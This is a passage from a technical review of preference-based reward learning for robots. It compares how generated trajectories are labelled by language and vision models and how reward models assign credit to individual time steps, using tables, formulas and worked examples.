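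| | CRED | Random trajectories | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was easy to choose" (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Correlation with the reference reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the reference reward, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Random trajectories in changed scenes were competitive with CRED on the street task when the users were simulated, but they did clearly worse with people, who also found them harder to judge. These trajectories did not have to reach the goal, which made them more varied. A simulated user can compute the reward of a pointless detour as easily as that of a sensible route, but a person has to make sense of the detour first. Tests with simulated users can therefore favour a way of generating trajectories that doesn't suit people.

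An important limitation of the ease ratings is that Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer trajectories that kept the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. This gave them the reference reward they needed, but it also removed much of the conflict between criteria. People with preferences of their own might find CRED's pairs harder to compare, because the program deliberately looks for trade-offs.

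### Which route makes choices clearer?

| Method | What the rater sees | Can the robot do it? | Time | Evidence of clearer choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST with contractors | One short clip from a learned simulator | Only if the simulator is accurate | About a minute per sketch | Not tested |
| ICPL | Six videos of trained policies | Yes, in simulation | Hours between rounds | Not measured |
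| Comparative language | One trajectory of a real arm | Yes, but the imagined improvement may be impossible | 11.3% less than a comparison | No pair to compare |
| CRED | Two paths drawn as arrows | Yes, according to the planner | Not reported | Higher ease ratings and lower workload |

CRED provides the only direct evidence that generated trajectories are easier for people to compare, but a planner generated those trajectories. ICPL and the comparative language study used language models, but neither measured how often raters were unsure. Their results are consistent with the idea that language models can help people teach robots, but they don't show that clearer comparisons were the reason.

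CRED looks like the best choice of the four for a robot that already has a good simulator and known features. ICPL is better suited to behaviour that is hard to describe in features, such as a natural jump, if the rater can wait. Corrections in words seem most useful when every available trajectory is bad in an obvious way.

The language model in RL-SaLLM-F writes the position of the gripper but not of the rest of the arm. Before people could compare these trajectories, a program would have to fill in the missing joints or draw the gripper's path as arrows, as Tung and colleagues did. If drawn this way, the jump to the button would appear as one long arrow. A person might prefer this trajectory because it reaches the button, or reject it because no arm moves like that. PRIMT's programs produce smoother paths, which should look more natural on video.

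A direct test could use the questions from the CRED study. The same people would judge pairs of the robot's own trajectories and pairs that include a generated one, without knowing which were which. Researchers could record how often people declined to choose, how long they took and whether they changed their answer when the order changed. The test would be most informative early in training.

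## Labelling the pairs with language and vision models

A generated trajectory makes a comparison clearer only if the rater can tell how it differs from the robot's own. That depends partly on the rater's input, because coordinates and images each leave out important information.

### What images and coordinates hide

RL-VLM-F, a system from 2024, was the starting point for labelling robot behaviour from images. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reprints its prompt, which asks a vision-language model to describe two images in turn, then answer 0 or 1 for the image that better achieves the goal, or −1 if there is no visible difference. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL-VLM-F needs more queries than PEBBLE because each segment is a single time step. Tu and colleagues point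 out that a single image also can't show whether an arm is approaching an object or moving away from it.

PRIMT gives its vision-language model 10 to 20 frames from each 100-step MetaWorld trajectory. A program picks the first and last frames, moments when the robot almost stops, abrupt changes in its motion, and the boundaries between phases of the task. The language model gets the full sequence of coordinates. Wang and colleagues show four pairs from the door-opening task in which one kind of input worked and the other failed:

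| What happened | Verdict from images | Verdict from coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Both failed, but only A moved steadily towards the handle | Undecided | A |
| Both opened the door, but B hesitated and drifted back | Missed the difference | A |
| A gripped the handle, B touched the hinge side of the door | A | Equal |
| Only A opened the door | A | Equal |

GPT-4o gave all of these verdicts, so the differences come from the input, not the model's general ability. The last mistake is the most worrying, because GPT-4o judged that both attempts had succeeded even though the coordinates it was given included the position of the door handle. A line of code that checked whether the handle had moved would have caught the error.

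Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the failures, so the examples don't show how often each one happens. For a broader test, they collected human expert labels for 200 pairs from the button-pressing task. The image-based labels were generally more accurate when the two sets of frames looked more different, and the coordinate-based labels were more accurate when one trajectory was much jerkier than the other. Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs into 20 groups of about ten, so the overall trend is more reliable than the result for any one group.

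### Asking again in the opposite order

On the button-pressing task, RL-SaLLM-F's order check raised accuracy from 58.2%, a sign that pairs were ambiguous, to 64.8%. In the full system, which also trains on generated trajectories, the check raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points on four tasks but discarded more than a third of the pairs.

The check removes only some of the guessed labels. Suppose that GPT-4o-mini guesses at random on 73% of the button-pressing pairs and judges the rest correctly, as its rate of contradictions suggested. Half of the guesses contradict each other and are removed, while the other half agree by luck and stay in the data. The remaining labels would then be 71% correct, close to the 72.3% that Tu and colleagues measured, but more than half of them would still be guesses.

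Tu and colleagues also tried labelling the contradictory pairs as ties, but found that discarding them was better. A tie label trains the reward model to predict a 50% chance that either segment is preferred. If the model correctly scores two segments 3.0 and 0, a tie label produces a loss of 1.55, compared with 0.05 for the correct label, so training pushes the two scores closer together. Ties did no harm in the B-Pref experiments, but the scripted teacher there declared a tie only when the true rewards were close.

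The check was still needed with a better model. On the drawer-opening task, it discarded 33.9% of pairs with GPT-4o and 34.8% with GPT-4o-mini, whose labels were less accurate. Many of those pairs may have been too close in quality to rank.

### Repeated votes and a confidence score

PRIMT asks each model about a pair several times, with the trajectories in random order. Each time, the model analyses both trajectories, gives a label, then checks its decision and states its confidence from 0 to 1. The most common label wins. The program then calculates an overall confidence:

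$$C = \frac{1}{2}\,\bar c + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{n}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of votes, $n$ is the number of votes for the winning label, and $\bar c$ is the average confidence stated in those $n$ votes. If four of five votes choose trajectory A with an average confidence of 0.9, the overall confidence is 0.85. Including the share of votes is sensible because a model can give an answer with high confidence and then give a different one when asked again.

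Asking a model about the same pair several times and taking a vote averages out random errors, but not a consistent misunderstanding of the task. Extra votes also soon stop helping. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot on labels from GPT-5-mini and varied the number of queries per pair. With one query, the robot learned slightly more slowly at first than with several, but reached nearly the same result. Using more than three queries brought no noticeable improvement.

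### Settling a conflict with soft rules

After voting, PRIMT has one label from images and one from coordinates. It combines them with four rules:

1. If the labels agree and at least one model is confident, use that label.
2. If they disagree, favour the image-based label when the vision-language model is confident and the frames look different.
3. If they disagree, favour the coordinate-based label when the language model is confident and one trajectory is jerkier than the other.
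4. If neither model is confident, leave the pair undecided.

"Confident" and "different" are matters of degree, so Wang and colleagues use probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. The value of "X and Y" is $\max(0, X+Y-1)$, which is 1 if both are fully true and 0 if both are half true. With a third condition Z, the value is $\max(0, X+Y+Z-2)$.

A rule is broken to the extent that its conditions are truer than its conclusion. If $F$ is the truth value of the conclusion, the penalty for a rule with three conditions is

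$$\max(0,\; X+Y+Z-2-F)$$

The appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper has −3 where it should have −2 in an example with three conditions. Three conditions can't add up to more than 3, so with −3 the penalty would always be zero. The −3 is correct for the full rule in the main text, which has a fourth condition, that the models disagree. This condition equals 1 during a conflict, so the full rule with −3 and the three-condition rule with −2 then give the same penalty.

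In this invented example, the vision-language model labels A as better with a confidence of 0.85, and the frames score 0.9 for visual difference. The language model labels B as better with a confidence of 0.70, and the trajectories score 0.6 for difference in jerkiness. The example gives every rule the same weight because Wang and colleagues don't report the weights they used.

In the image rule, the three conditions are that the vision-language model chose A (1), that it is confident (0.85) and that the frames differ (0.9). Together they have a value of 0.75. The same calculation for the coordinate rule gives $1 + 0.70 + 0.6 - 2 = 0.30$. The program then compares the possible labels:

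| Final label | Penalty from the image rule | Penalty from the coordinate rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Undecided | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.05 |

A has the lower total, so it wins. Wang and colleagues' formula also allows the labels to be fractions that add up to 1. With squared penalties, A gets 0.725 and B gets 0.275, so A still wins.

With equal weights, the difference scores matter as much as the confidence scores in resolving the conflict. The method adds each model's confidence to the difference score for its kind of input, and the larger sum wins. Here the sums are 1.75 and 1.30, so A wins. If the language model's confidence were 0.90, it would be the more confident model, but its sum would be 1.50 and A would still win.

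The formulas also have two weaknesses. First, the difference scores come from applying a sigmoid function to a distance. A standard sigmoid gives 0.5 at a distance of zero, so even identical frames would count as half different. Second, the fourth rule has an effect only if the two confidences add up to less than 1. If each model's five votes split 2–2–1 and its stated confidence is 0.8, each overall confidence is still 0.6, so the sum is 1.2 and the rule has no effect. PRIMT can still leave a pair undecided when the models vote for that, but it can easily miss the models' uncertainty when their stated confidence is too high.

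### What the fusion tests found

Wang and colleagues also removed each stage of the labelling process on the door-opening and object-picking tasks. The robots did significantly worse without repeated voting, and worse still when the program skipped the soft rules and took the label from whichever model was more confident. Both versions also produced less accurate labels than the full system. The labels came from separate training runs, so part of the gap in accuracy may reflect robots whose behaviour was harder to judge. But the lower success rates are good evidence that both stages help.

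A simpler method gives one model the images and the coordinates together. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and attribute the robots' poor performance to the input overwhelming the model. That is plausible, but this baseline also lacked PRIMT's generated trajectories and counterfactual edits, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of combining the inputs. A newer model might also handle the combination better.

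### Training a model to compare trajectories

Prompted models are general-purpose, but Liang and colleagues trained a model called Robometer specifically to judge robots. They started from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Given two videos and a task description, Robometer learns to predict which video shows the task done better. It also learns to estimate progress in each frame and to recognise success.

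Liang and colleagues tested Robometer against GPT-5-mini using the RL-VLM-F prompt. They used six new sets of robot recordings, with 500 comparisons of each type per set.

| Type of pair | GPT-5-mini, prompted | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different quality | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Different tasks | 65.1% | 97.6% |

The gap is large and appears in all six sets, but training is only one possible reason. GPT-5-mini got only the last frame of each trajectory, while Robometer got eight. The prompt also allows the answer "no discernible difference", which apparently counts as wrong, so 55.5% is a little further above guessing than it looks. A fairer test would give both models the same frames.

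The same GPT-5-mini did much better on another benchmark, RoboRewardBench, where models rate a robot's performance from 1 to 5. Its average error was 0.69, compared with 0.67 for the best of the trained models and 0.75 for a version of Robometer trained on the benchmark's own data. So the low accuracy in the table doesn't mean that prompted models judge robots poorly in general, but it is a good reason not to rely on final frames when the quality of the movement matters.

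Robometer compares the two videos in a single pass, so it can use details of one while processing the other. Liang and colleagues also trained a version that scored each video separately and compared the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. They measured how well each version's rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The single-pass version reached 0.64 and the separate version 0.33. This suggests that a rater should get both trajectories at once, even if the reward model trained on its labels will later score them one at a time.

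### Sending uncertain pairs to a better rater

Ghosh and colleagues use a cheap model for most labels and a more reliable rater, which they call an oracle, for the rest. The oracle can be a person or a large vision-language model. Their system, ROVED, works as follows:

1. A small model called LIV turns the task description and each image into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The segment with the higher total similarity over its 50 steps wins.
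2. The program checks how surprising this label is to the current reward model. For a definite label, the measure is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to that label.
3. If the surprise is below a lower threshold, the program keeps the label. If it is above 6.9, which means the reward model gave the label less than one chance in a thousand, the program reverses it.
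4. Pairs between the two thresholds can go to the oracle, up to a fixed budget. The oracle's answers train both the reward model and a small set of extra layers on top of LIV.

The lower threshold adapts during training and includes an allowance that shrinks over time, so the program doesn't reject too many labels while the robot's behaviour is changing quickly.

On most of eight MetaWorld tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels. It needed 63.5% fewer for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for sweeping an object into a target area and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When ROVED started with a version of LIV already adapted to a related task, it needed up to 90% fewer. Sending random pairs to the oracle worked less well than sending the uncertain ones, though it could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of oracle labels.

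Ghosh and colleagues don't say who acted as the oracle in these experiments. It was almost certainly a scripted teacher, given the budgets of thousands of labels and five runs per task, so the savings may not hold with human labellers. In a separate test with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 queries as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. Each Gemini query took about five seconds, while the small model took less than a hundredth of a second.

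The filter's main weakness is that the reward model learns from many of the labels it later checks. If LIV repeatedly makes the same mistake, the reward model can learn it, and later examples will no longer be surprising, so the filter is better at finding occasional errors than consistent ones.

### Asking about each objective separately

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* found that people gave more useful answers when they judged one criterion at a time. Chen and colleagues tried the same idea with GPT-5-mini. Their system, MAPL, compares the movements of a simulated four-legged robot on how well it follows the commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. A reward model learns a separate score for each criterion and adds the scores using weights the designer chooses.

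They checked the labels on 100 pairs, using parts of an expert-written reward as the reference:

| How they asked | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 63% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three verdicts | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, repeated queries | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The 63% is not directly comparable with the other figures, because the overall verdict had to match the full expert reward and each separate verdict had to match only one part of it. The fair comparison is between the last two rows. The improvement for speed is too large to be due to chance, but with only 100 pairs, the improvement for stability could be. Chen and colleagues changed the prompts and the number of queries together, so they can't say how much each contributed.

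On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, the robots trained on these labels followed commanded speeds at least as well as robots trained on the expert reward. This is impressive because the system uses no hand-written reward during training. However, the prompts contain some of what a designer would otherwise write into the reward. The speed prompt, for example, tells the model to compare the actual velocity with the commanded one at each step, which a program could do without errors. Writing the whole reward is harder, and the robots did worse when a language model wrote reward code from the same prompts.

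The objectives still conflict when the questions are separate, but the designer, rather than the rater, now has to decide how much smoothness matters compared with speed. Chen and colleagues gave smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles than on flat ground. Leaving this decision to the designer is probably an improvement, because the designer can see and adjust a weight but can't see how a model balanced three objectives in a single verdict.

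### When the same model writes and judges

GPT-4o generates PRIMT's trajectories, judges them, and checks its own counterfactual edits. A mistake about the task, such as treating a pull door as a push door, can therefore affect both the trajectories and the labels.

None of the checks above reliably finds this kind of error. A model with a systematic error will give the same answer when the order changes, its votes will agree, and its stated confidence will be high. Its image-based and coordinate-based labels may also agree, because they come from the same model.

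Raters who agree more often can still produce worse labels if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and about 6% of those agreed labels are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, and 20% of the labels are wrong.

This is an argument rather than a measured result. To test it, researchers could compare label accuracy on pairs that include a generated trajectory with accuracy on pairs that contain only the robot's own, and then repeat the comparison with a judge from a different model family. If the first judge were less accurate on pairs with a generated trajectory and the second were not, shared errors would be the likely cause.

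Using a judge from a different model family from the generator is an easy precaution, though models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes. Running the generated actions in a simulator and judging images of the results should help more.

### Which pairs should go to a person

A person's time is best spent on pairs that the models label differently, each with high confidence. In the door-opening examples, a person watching the video would quickly notice a gripper on the wrong side of the door. Pairs on which ROVED's model-generated label contradicts its reward model are also good candidates for human labelling.

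Near-ties are usually not worth sending to a person, who will probably struggle with them too. It is better to drop the pair or replace one of its trajectories. When the models disagree because they use different criteria, a person can say which criterion matters, and that answer may also determine the labels for many other pairs.

A person should also check a random sample of the pairs on which every model agrees, especially those that include generated trajectories. Filters based on disagreement never select these pairs, so they would miss any errors the models share. The sample can be small. If 5% of the agreed labels are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong label. When a person finds one, the designer should look for the same mistake in similar pairs as well as correcting that label.

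## Assigning credit to individual time steps

Even when every label is correct, the reward model still has to divide the credit for each verdict among the time steps.

### Two rewards that fit the same answer

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cube, and a rater prefers the five steps below to a segment in which the arm drifts about. Two possible reward models score the steps like this:

| Step | What the arm does | Model 1 | Model 2 |
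|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves above the cube | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Lowers the open gripper around it | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | Closes the gripper | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Lifts the cube | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Holds it up | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| | **Total** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

If the drifting segment totals 0 under both models, they fit the rater's answer equally well, but they would train the robot to behave very differently. Model 2 gives no reward for hovering, whereas under model 1 an arm that hovers above the cube for five steps also earns 3.0, so it gains nothing by picking the cube up.

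Left to itself, training tends towards model 1. Let $P$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's answer. For any step $t$ of the winning segment, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat r_t} = -(1-P)$$

The right-hand side is the same for every step, so training pushes up the score of each step in the winning segment and pushes down the score of each step in the losing segment with equal strength. If each state had its own adjustable score, starting at zero, this one comparison would divide credit evenly among the steps.

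More comparisons help when the two segments share steps. Suppose another losing segment also moves above the cube and lowers the gripper, but never closes it. The first two steps now appear in both segments and their rewards cancel, so the difference has to come from the last three. The more alike two segments are, the fewer steps can explain the rater's preference. But similar segments are also the hardest to judge, so a rater may be unable to choose between the pairs that would be most informative about individual steps.

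Shorter segments also leave fewer time steps that could explain a preference. Comparing two 100-step segments, the length PRIMT uses, gives one answer about 200 rewards, while comparing two of RL-SaLLM-F's ten-step segments gives one answer about 20. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Its experiments use full trajectories to simulate human preferences more realistically, but according to the paper, the resulting credit assignment problem may explain some of the noise in the results.

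Another option is to train the policy without rewards for single steps. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods learn from whole segments but then rely on per-step estimates that this training doesn't make reliable. Its method updates the policy with an advantage for the whole segment, meaning how much better the segment is than the policy's usual behaviour. The paper reports that this consistently outperformed existing methods on simulated manipulation and walking tasks. The policy becomes less dependent on knowing which step was decisive, though the method doesn't identify that step.

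### Flat rewards in practice

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi et al., 2025) compares learned rewards with the true ones on MetaWorld tasks. In a task where a robot arm had to close a box, a standard reward model gave almost the same score to every step in a segment. In a peg-unplugging task, more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of the model's scores were around 0.4 to 0.5.

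The loss pushes equally on every step in a segment, which better explains why it doesn't single out individual steps than Gao and colleagues' account does. They say the loss stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred segment has the higher total, but its gradient shrinks gradually. The gradient on each step has a magnitude of 0.5 when the totals are equal, 0.27 when the preferred segment leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. Even if the gradient stayed at full strength, it would still be the same for every step in a segment.

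### Learning which steps matter

Several methods give some steps more weight than others. Preference Transformer, from 2023, replaces the usual reward network with a transformer, a type of network that learns how much weight to give each part of a sequence. It can therefore learn that a few moments decide a comparison. However, Gao and colleagues point out that it learns only from preferences between whole segments, so nothing ensures that it gives the most weight to the right steps. In their tests, its predicted reward varied more within a segment than the standard model's but was still far from the true reward. With 200 labels, it beat the standard model on only two of eight tasks.

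Hindsight PRIOR, from 2024, adds another loss. By Gao and colleagues' account, it adds up the predicted rewards in a segment and shares out the total according to each step's weight. Then it trains each step's reward towards that share:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \sum_t \big(\hat r_t - w_t R\big)^2$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight of step $t$ and $R$ is the segment's total. Suppose closing the gripper has a weight of 60% and every other step has 10%. With a total of 3.0, the target is 1.8 for closing the gripper and 0.3 for each of the other steps. Model 1 has a loss of 1.8 on this segment, so it no longer scores as well as every other model that predicts the same total.

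The result depends on where the weights come from. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method that trains a transformer to predict how the environment will change and uses it to estimate which states are important. But an important state isn't always a good one. If the arm knocks over a cup on the way to the cube, the accident strongly affects what happens next. If the segment is still preferred, the formula would give the accident a large share of the positive total.

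### Comparing each step with a demonstration

Gao and colleagues take their weights from an expert's demonstration of the task. For each step in a labelled segment, a program finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The weight is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The program then uses the weighted sum of the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the ordinary sum.

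Suppose the distances for the five cube steps are 1.4, 1.4, 0, 0.7 and 0.7. With $\tau$ at 0.7, which worked best in their tests, the weights are 7%, 7%, 50%, 18% and 18%. Training now raises the reward for closing the gripper about seven times as strongly as the reward for moving above the cube.

Similarity to an expert is only a rough guide to a step's importance, though. If every attempt starts from the same position, the opening steps will closely match the demonstration and get high weights without affecting which attempt is better. The weights also apply to the losing segment, so if an arm approaches the cube exactly as the expert did and then misses it, training lowers the predicted reward most for the approach. Other comparisons should correct much of this, since good approaches also appear in winning segments.

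The method worked well in experiments on eight MetaWorld tasks. The robot learned from a fixed set of past experience, one demonstration and 200 preference labels, which apparently came from a scripted teacher. These are the average success rates across the tasks:

| Method | Uses the demonstration? | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | No | 42% |
| Preference Transformer | No | 39% |
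| D-REX, adapted | Yes | 45% |
| Demonstration-based weights | Yes | 69% |

D-REX is the more informative comparison because it also uses the demonstration, adding pairs in which the expert's trajectory is preferred to the robot's. The weights outperform D-REX on all eight tasks, so access to a demonstration alone doesn't explain their advantage.

Gao and colleagues also put their weights into the loss from Hindsight PRIOR. Success on a sweeping task was 37%, compared with 75% when they put the weights directly into the Bradley-Terry formula. This shows that good weights can help much less when applied through a separate loss, possibly because the two losses conflict. It doesn't test Hindsight PRIOR itself, which gets its weights differently.

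A further test used 200 labels from experienced human annotators. The robot closed the box 56% of the time and swept an object into a target area 70% of the time. Preference Transformer reached 19% and 39% with the same kind of labels. These results are encouraging for learning from people, although the annotators compared policies of different skill levels, which probably made the choices easier than usual. The standard reward model was also not tested with human labels.

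### Asking the rater for a reason

A person who has just chosen a trajectory can often say why. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) uses a language model to turn that explanation into highlighted steps in the trajectory.

1. The person picks the better of two segments and may add a comment.
2. The language model receives the comment and a list of features that the designer has chosen, such as the robot's speed and its distance from people. For each feature the comment mentions, the model reports whether the person liked the robot's behaviour and whether the feature's value was high or low.
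3. A program calculates that feature at every step of the preferred segment and finds the stretch where it is highest or lowest.
4. The program adds a term to the loss that raises the reward for stretches the person liked and lowers it for those the person disliked.

In one example, a robot moves along a corridor with people in it, and the person giving feedback says that the chosen robot kept further from a person or wall and "moved at a slower pace". The language model outputs two good points, a large distance from people and a low speed. If the robot's speed over five steps was 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, and each highlight is two steps long, the program highlights the third and fourth steps, where the speed was lowest.

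The added terms have the wrong signs in the printed formulas, which would lower the reward for the behaviour people liked. The text describes the opposite, so this is presumably a misprint.

This uses the rater's time efficiently, because a short comment can narrow down the reason for a preference far more than another comparison can. But the program may link the comment to the wrong steps. Someone who says that the robot moved slowly may mean the whole segment, but the program highlights only the slowest part, which could be a moment when the robot had stopped for an unrelated reason. The designer also has to anticipate the relevant features and write code to measure them.

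*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* also uses people's reasons, but to pick out features rather than time steps. This is meant to prevent causal confusion, in which the reward model learns from something that accompanied the preferred trajectories only by coincidence.

### Spoiling one step of a good trajectory

PRIMT creates new trajectories to find out which steps mattered. The idea is to take a winning trajectory, make one small part of it worse and leave the rest alone. If the edited copy loses to the original, the edited part must be responsible. Wang and colleagues call this hindsight augmentation because it takes place after a rater has judged the original pair. It works as follows:

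1. **Find the steps that mattered.** When PRIMT's raters have clearly preferred one trajectory, the language model looks for the steps that caused the preference. It receives the numbers of the key frames as suggestions but can choose other steps.
2. **Edit one of them.** The model makes a small change at a chosen step, such as closing the gripper slightly late or moving it a little to one side. It may also smooth two or three steps on either side so that the motion doesn't jump.
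3. **Remove large edits.** A program adds up the absolute differences between the edited states and actions and the original ones, and discards the copy if the total is too large.
4. **Check the result.** The language model compares the copy with the original, using the same repeated voting as for other pairs. The program stores the copy only if the original wins.

The model can repeat the process to make up to five copies of each trajectory.

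This avoids the conflict between clear comparisons and useful ones. Two real trajectories rarely differ at only one moment, and when they do, a rater might not notice the difference. Here the program can locate the difference because the language model put it there. The check also improves on RL-SaLLM-F, which has none.

However, PRIMT deliberately keeps the edits small, which makes the pair useful but also makes the check difficult because the two trajectories are nearly alike. If the model can't detect a difference and picks a winner at random, the copy still has about an even chance of passing. The check also uses only coordinates, so the model can miss mistakes such as a gripper on the wrong side of a door.

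Another problem is that Wang and colleagues want an edit that reverses the original preference, but they compare the edited trajectory only with the unedited one. Suppose trajectory A beat trajectory B because A opened the door. A copy of A that hesitates before opening the door is worse than A, so it passes the check. But it would still beat B because it opens the door, so A's lack of hesitation was not why it won. Comparing the copy with B as well would reveal this.

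### The auxiliary loss

Wang and colleagues add another loss for the edited copies. Let $s^*_t$ be a state in the original and $s^{cf}_t$ the matching state in the copy, and let $H_t$ be 1 at the edited steps and 0 elsewhere.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \sum_t H_t \log\!\big(1+e^{\hat r(s^{cf}_t)-\hat r(s^*_t)}\big) + \sum_t (1-H_t)\big(\hat r(s^*_t)-\hat r(s^{cf}_t)\big)^2$$

The left-hand sum, the contrast term, is small when the original has the higher reward at the edited steps. The right-hand sum, the consistency term, is small when the two trajectories have the same reward everywhere else. The formula leaves out the actions, presumably for brevity, since PRIMT's reward model scores them too. The full loss is

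$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\lambda$ brings the added loss to about the same size as the ordinary preference loss.

In this invented example, the language model has edited the third step and smoothed its neighbours:

| Step | Original | Copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 (smoothed) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
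| 3 (edited) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 (smoothed) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.0, which gives a preference loss of 0.31. If only the third step counts as edited, the contrast term is 0.47 and the consistency term is $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.13$, so the auxiliary loss is 0.60.

Now suppose the whole difference of 1.0 is at the third step. The preference loss is still 0.31, but the auxiliary loss falls to 0.31 because the consistency term is zero and the contrast term is smaller. The auxiliary loss is therefore lower when the model puts the difference where the edit was, as Wang and colleagues intended.

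### When only one step changes

The auxiliary loss adds much less when the copy differs from the original at exactly one step. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the result follows from their formulas.

Suppose the edit changes only step $k$, and each reward depends only on the state and action at that step. Every other step is the same in both trajectories, so its reward cancels in the ordinary preference loss. If $\delta = \hat r(s^*_k)-\hat r(s^{cf}_k)$ is the difference that remains, then

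$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \log(1+e^{-\delta})$$

This is exactly the contrast term. The consistency term is zero, because the reward model can't give different scores to identical inputs. The full loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} = (1+\lambda)\log(1+e^{-\delta})$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the only effect of the auxiliary loss is to count the pair twice. The edited copy already isolates the step, so the standard loss from 2017 is enough to learn from it.

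The contrast term can have a larger effect when several steps change. Suppose two edited steps have differences of 2 and −1, so the reward model scores the copy higher at the second step. The preference loss depends only on the sum of the differences, 1, and is 0.31. The contrast term treats the steps separately and is 1.44, mostly because of the second step. This is useful if both edits made the trajectory worse. If one was harmless, the term still trains the model to give that edited step a lower reward than the original.

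Smoothing also changes several steps, and Wang and colleagues don't specify whether those steps count as edited. If the steps don't count, the consistency term trains the reward model to ignore small changes close to the decisive moment. That is sensible when the changes only smooth the motion. But the reward model should not learn to ignore a one-centimetre shift near a door handle, which can make the robot miss the handle instead of gripping it.

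Even a perfect single-step edit doesn't fully solve the credit assignment problem. Suppose the copy of the cube trajectory keeps the gripper open at step 3. Model 2 could score the original step at 1.0 and the edited one at 0. Model 1 could keep its flat 0.6 for the original and give the edited step −0.4. The difference is 1.0 in both cases, so the pair can't distinguish between the two models.

In practice, training on this pair would probably favour model 2. The edited step shows an open gripper around the cube, which is almost the same as step 2. It would be hard to train a neural network to score one at −0.4 and the other at 0.6, so lowering the edited step's reward would lower step 2's reward too. The benefit depends on the network giving similar states similar rewards, which a suitable edit makes likely but doesn't guarantee.

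### How a pause shifts the later steps

Wang and colleagues show two edited trajectories of a robot moving a cube. In one, the robot hesitates briefly before grasping the cube, and in the other, it holds the cube longer before releasing it. They describe all other steps as unchanged, but a delay usually makes everything after it happen later.

The table shows what a one-step pause does to the five-step example. The rewards are invented and rise as the arm makes progress.

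| Step | Original | Reward | Copy with a pause | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves above the cube | 0.2 | Moves above the cube | 0.2 |
| 2 | Lowers the gripper | 0.4 | Lowers the gripper | 0.4 |
| 3 | Closes the gripper | 0.6 | Waits | 0.4 |
| 4 | Lifts the cube | 0.8 | Closes the gripper | 0.6 |
| 5 | Holds it up | 1.0 | Lifts the cube | 0.8 |

The ordinary preference loss handles this well because closing the gripper and lifting the cube cancel, even though they happen at different times. That leaves holding the cube up compared with waiting, a difference of 0.6. The pause used up a step that the robot could have spent with the task complete.

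The auxiliary loss compares the trajectories row by row, so its effect depends on which steps count as edited. If only step 3 counts, the consistency term pushes the reward for lifting the cube to equal the reward for closing the gripper, and the reward for holding the cube up to equal the reward for lifting it. The term would penalise the sensible rewards in the table by 0.08 and favour a flat reward after the grasp, which is the problem it is meant to solve.

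If steps 3 to 5 all count as edited, the effect is the opposite. The contrast term then favours rewarding closing the gripper more than waiting, lifting more than closing, and holding more than lifting. That would usefully teach the model a reward that rises with progress. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they set $H_t$ for delays, so their results could include either effect.

In a 100-step trajectory, neighbouring steps are much more alike than in this example, so a one-step delay would have little effect in either direction, though a longer pause would have more. The language model could keep the later steps in place by having the arm move faster after the pause, but then several steps would change and the robot might not be able to move that fast. A simple solution is to match the steps by what the robot is doing, and then apply the auxiliary loss.

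### Edits without consequences

A small change to a trajectory can alter everything that follows. If the gripper closes a centimetre to the side of a door handle, the door should stay shut. But if the language model edits only that moment, the door still swings open later in the trajectory, with nothing pulling it.

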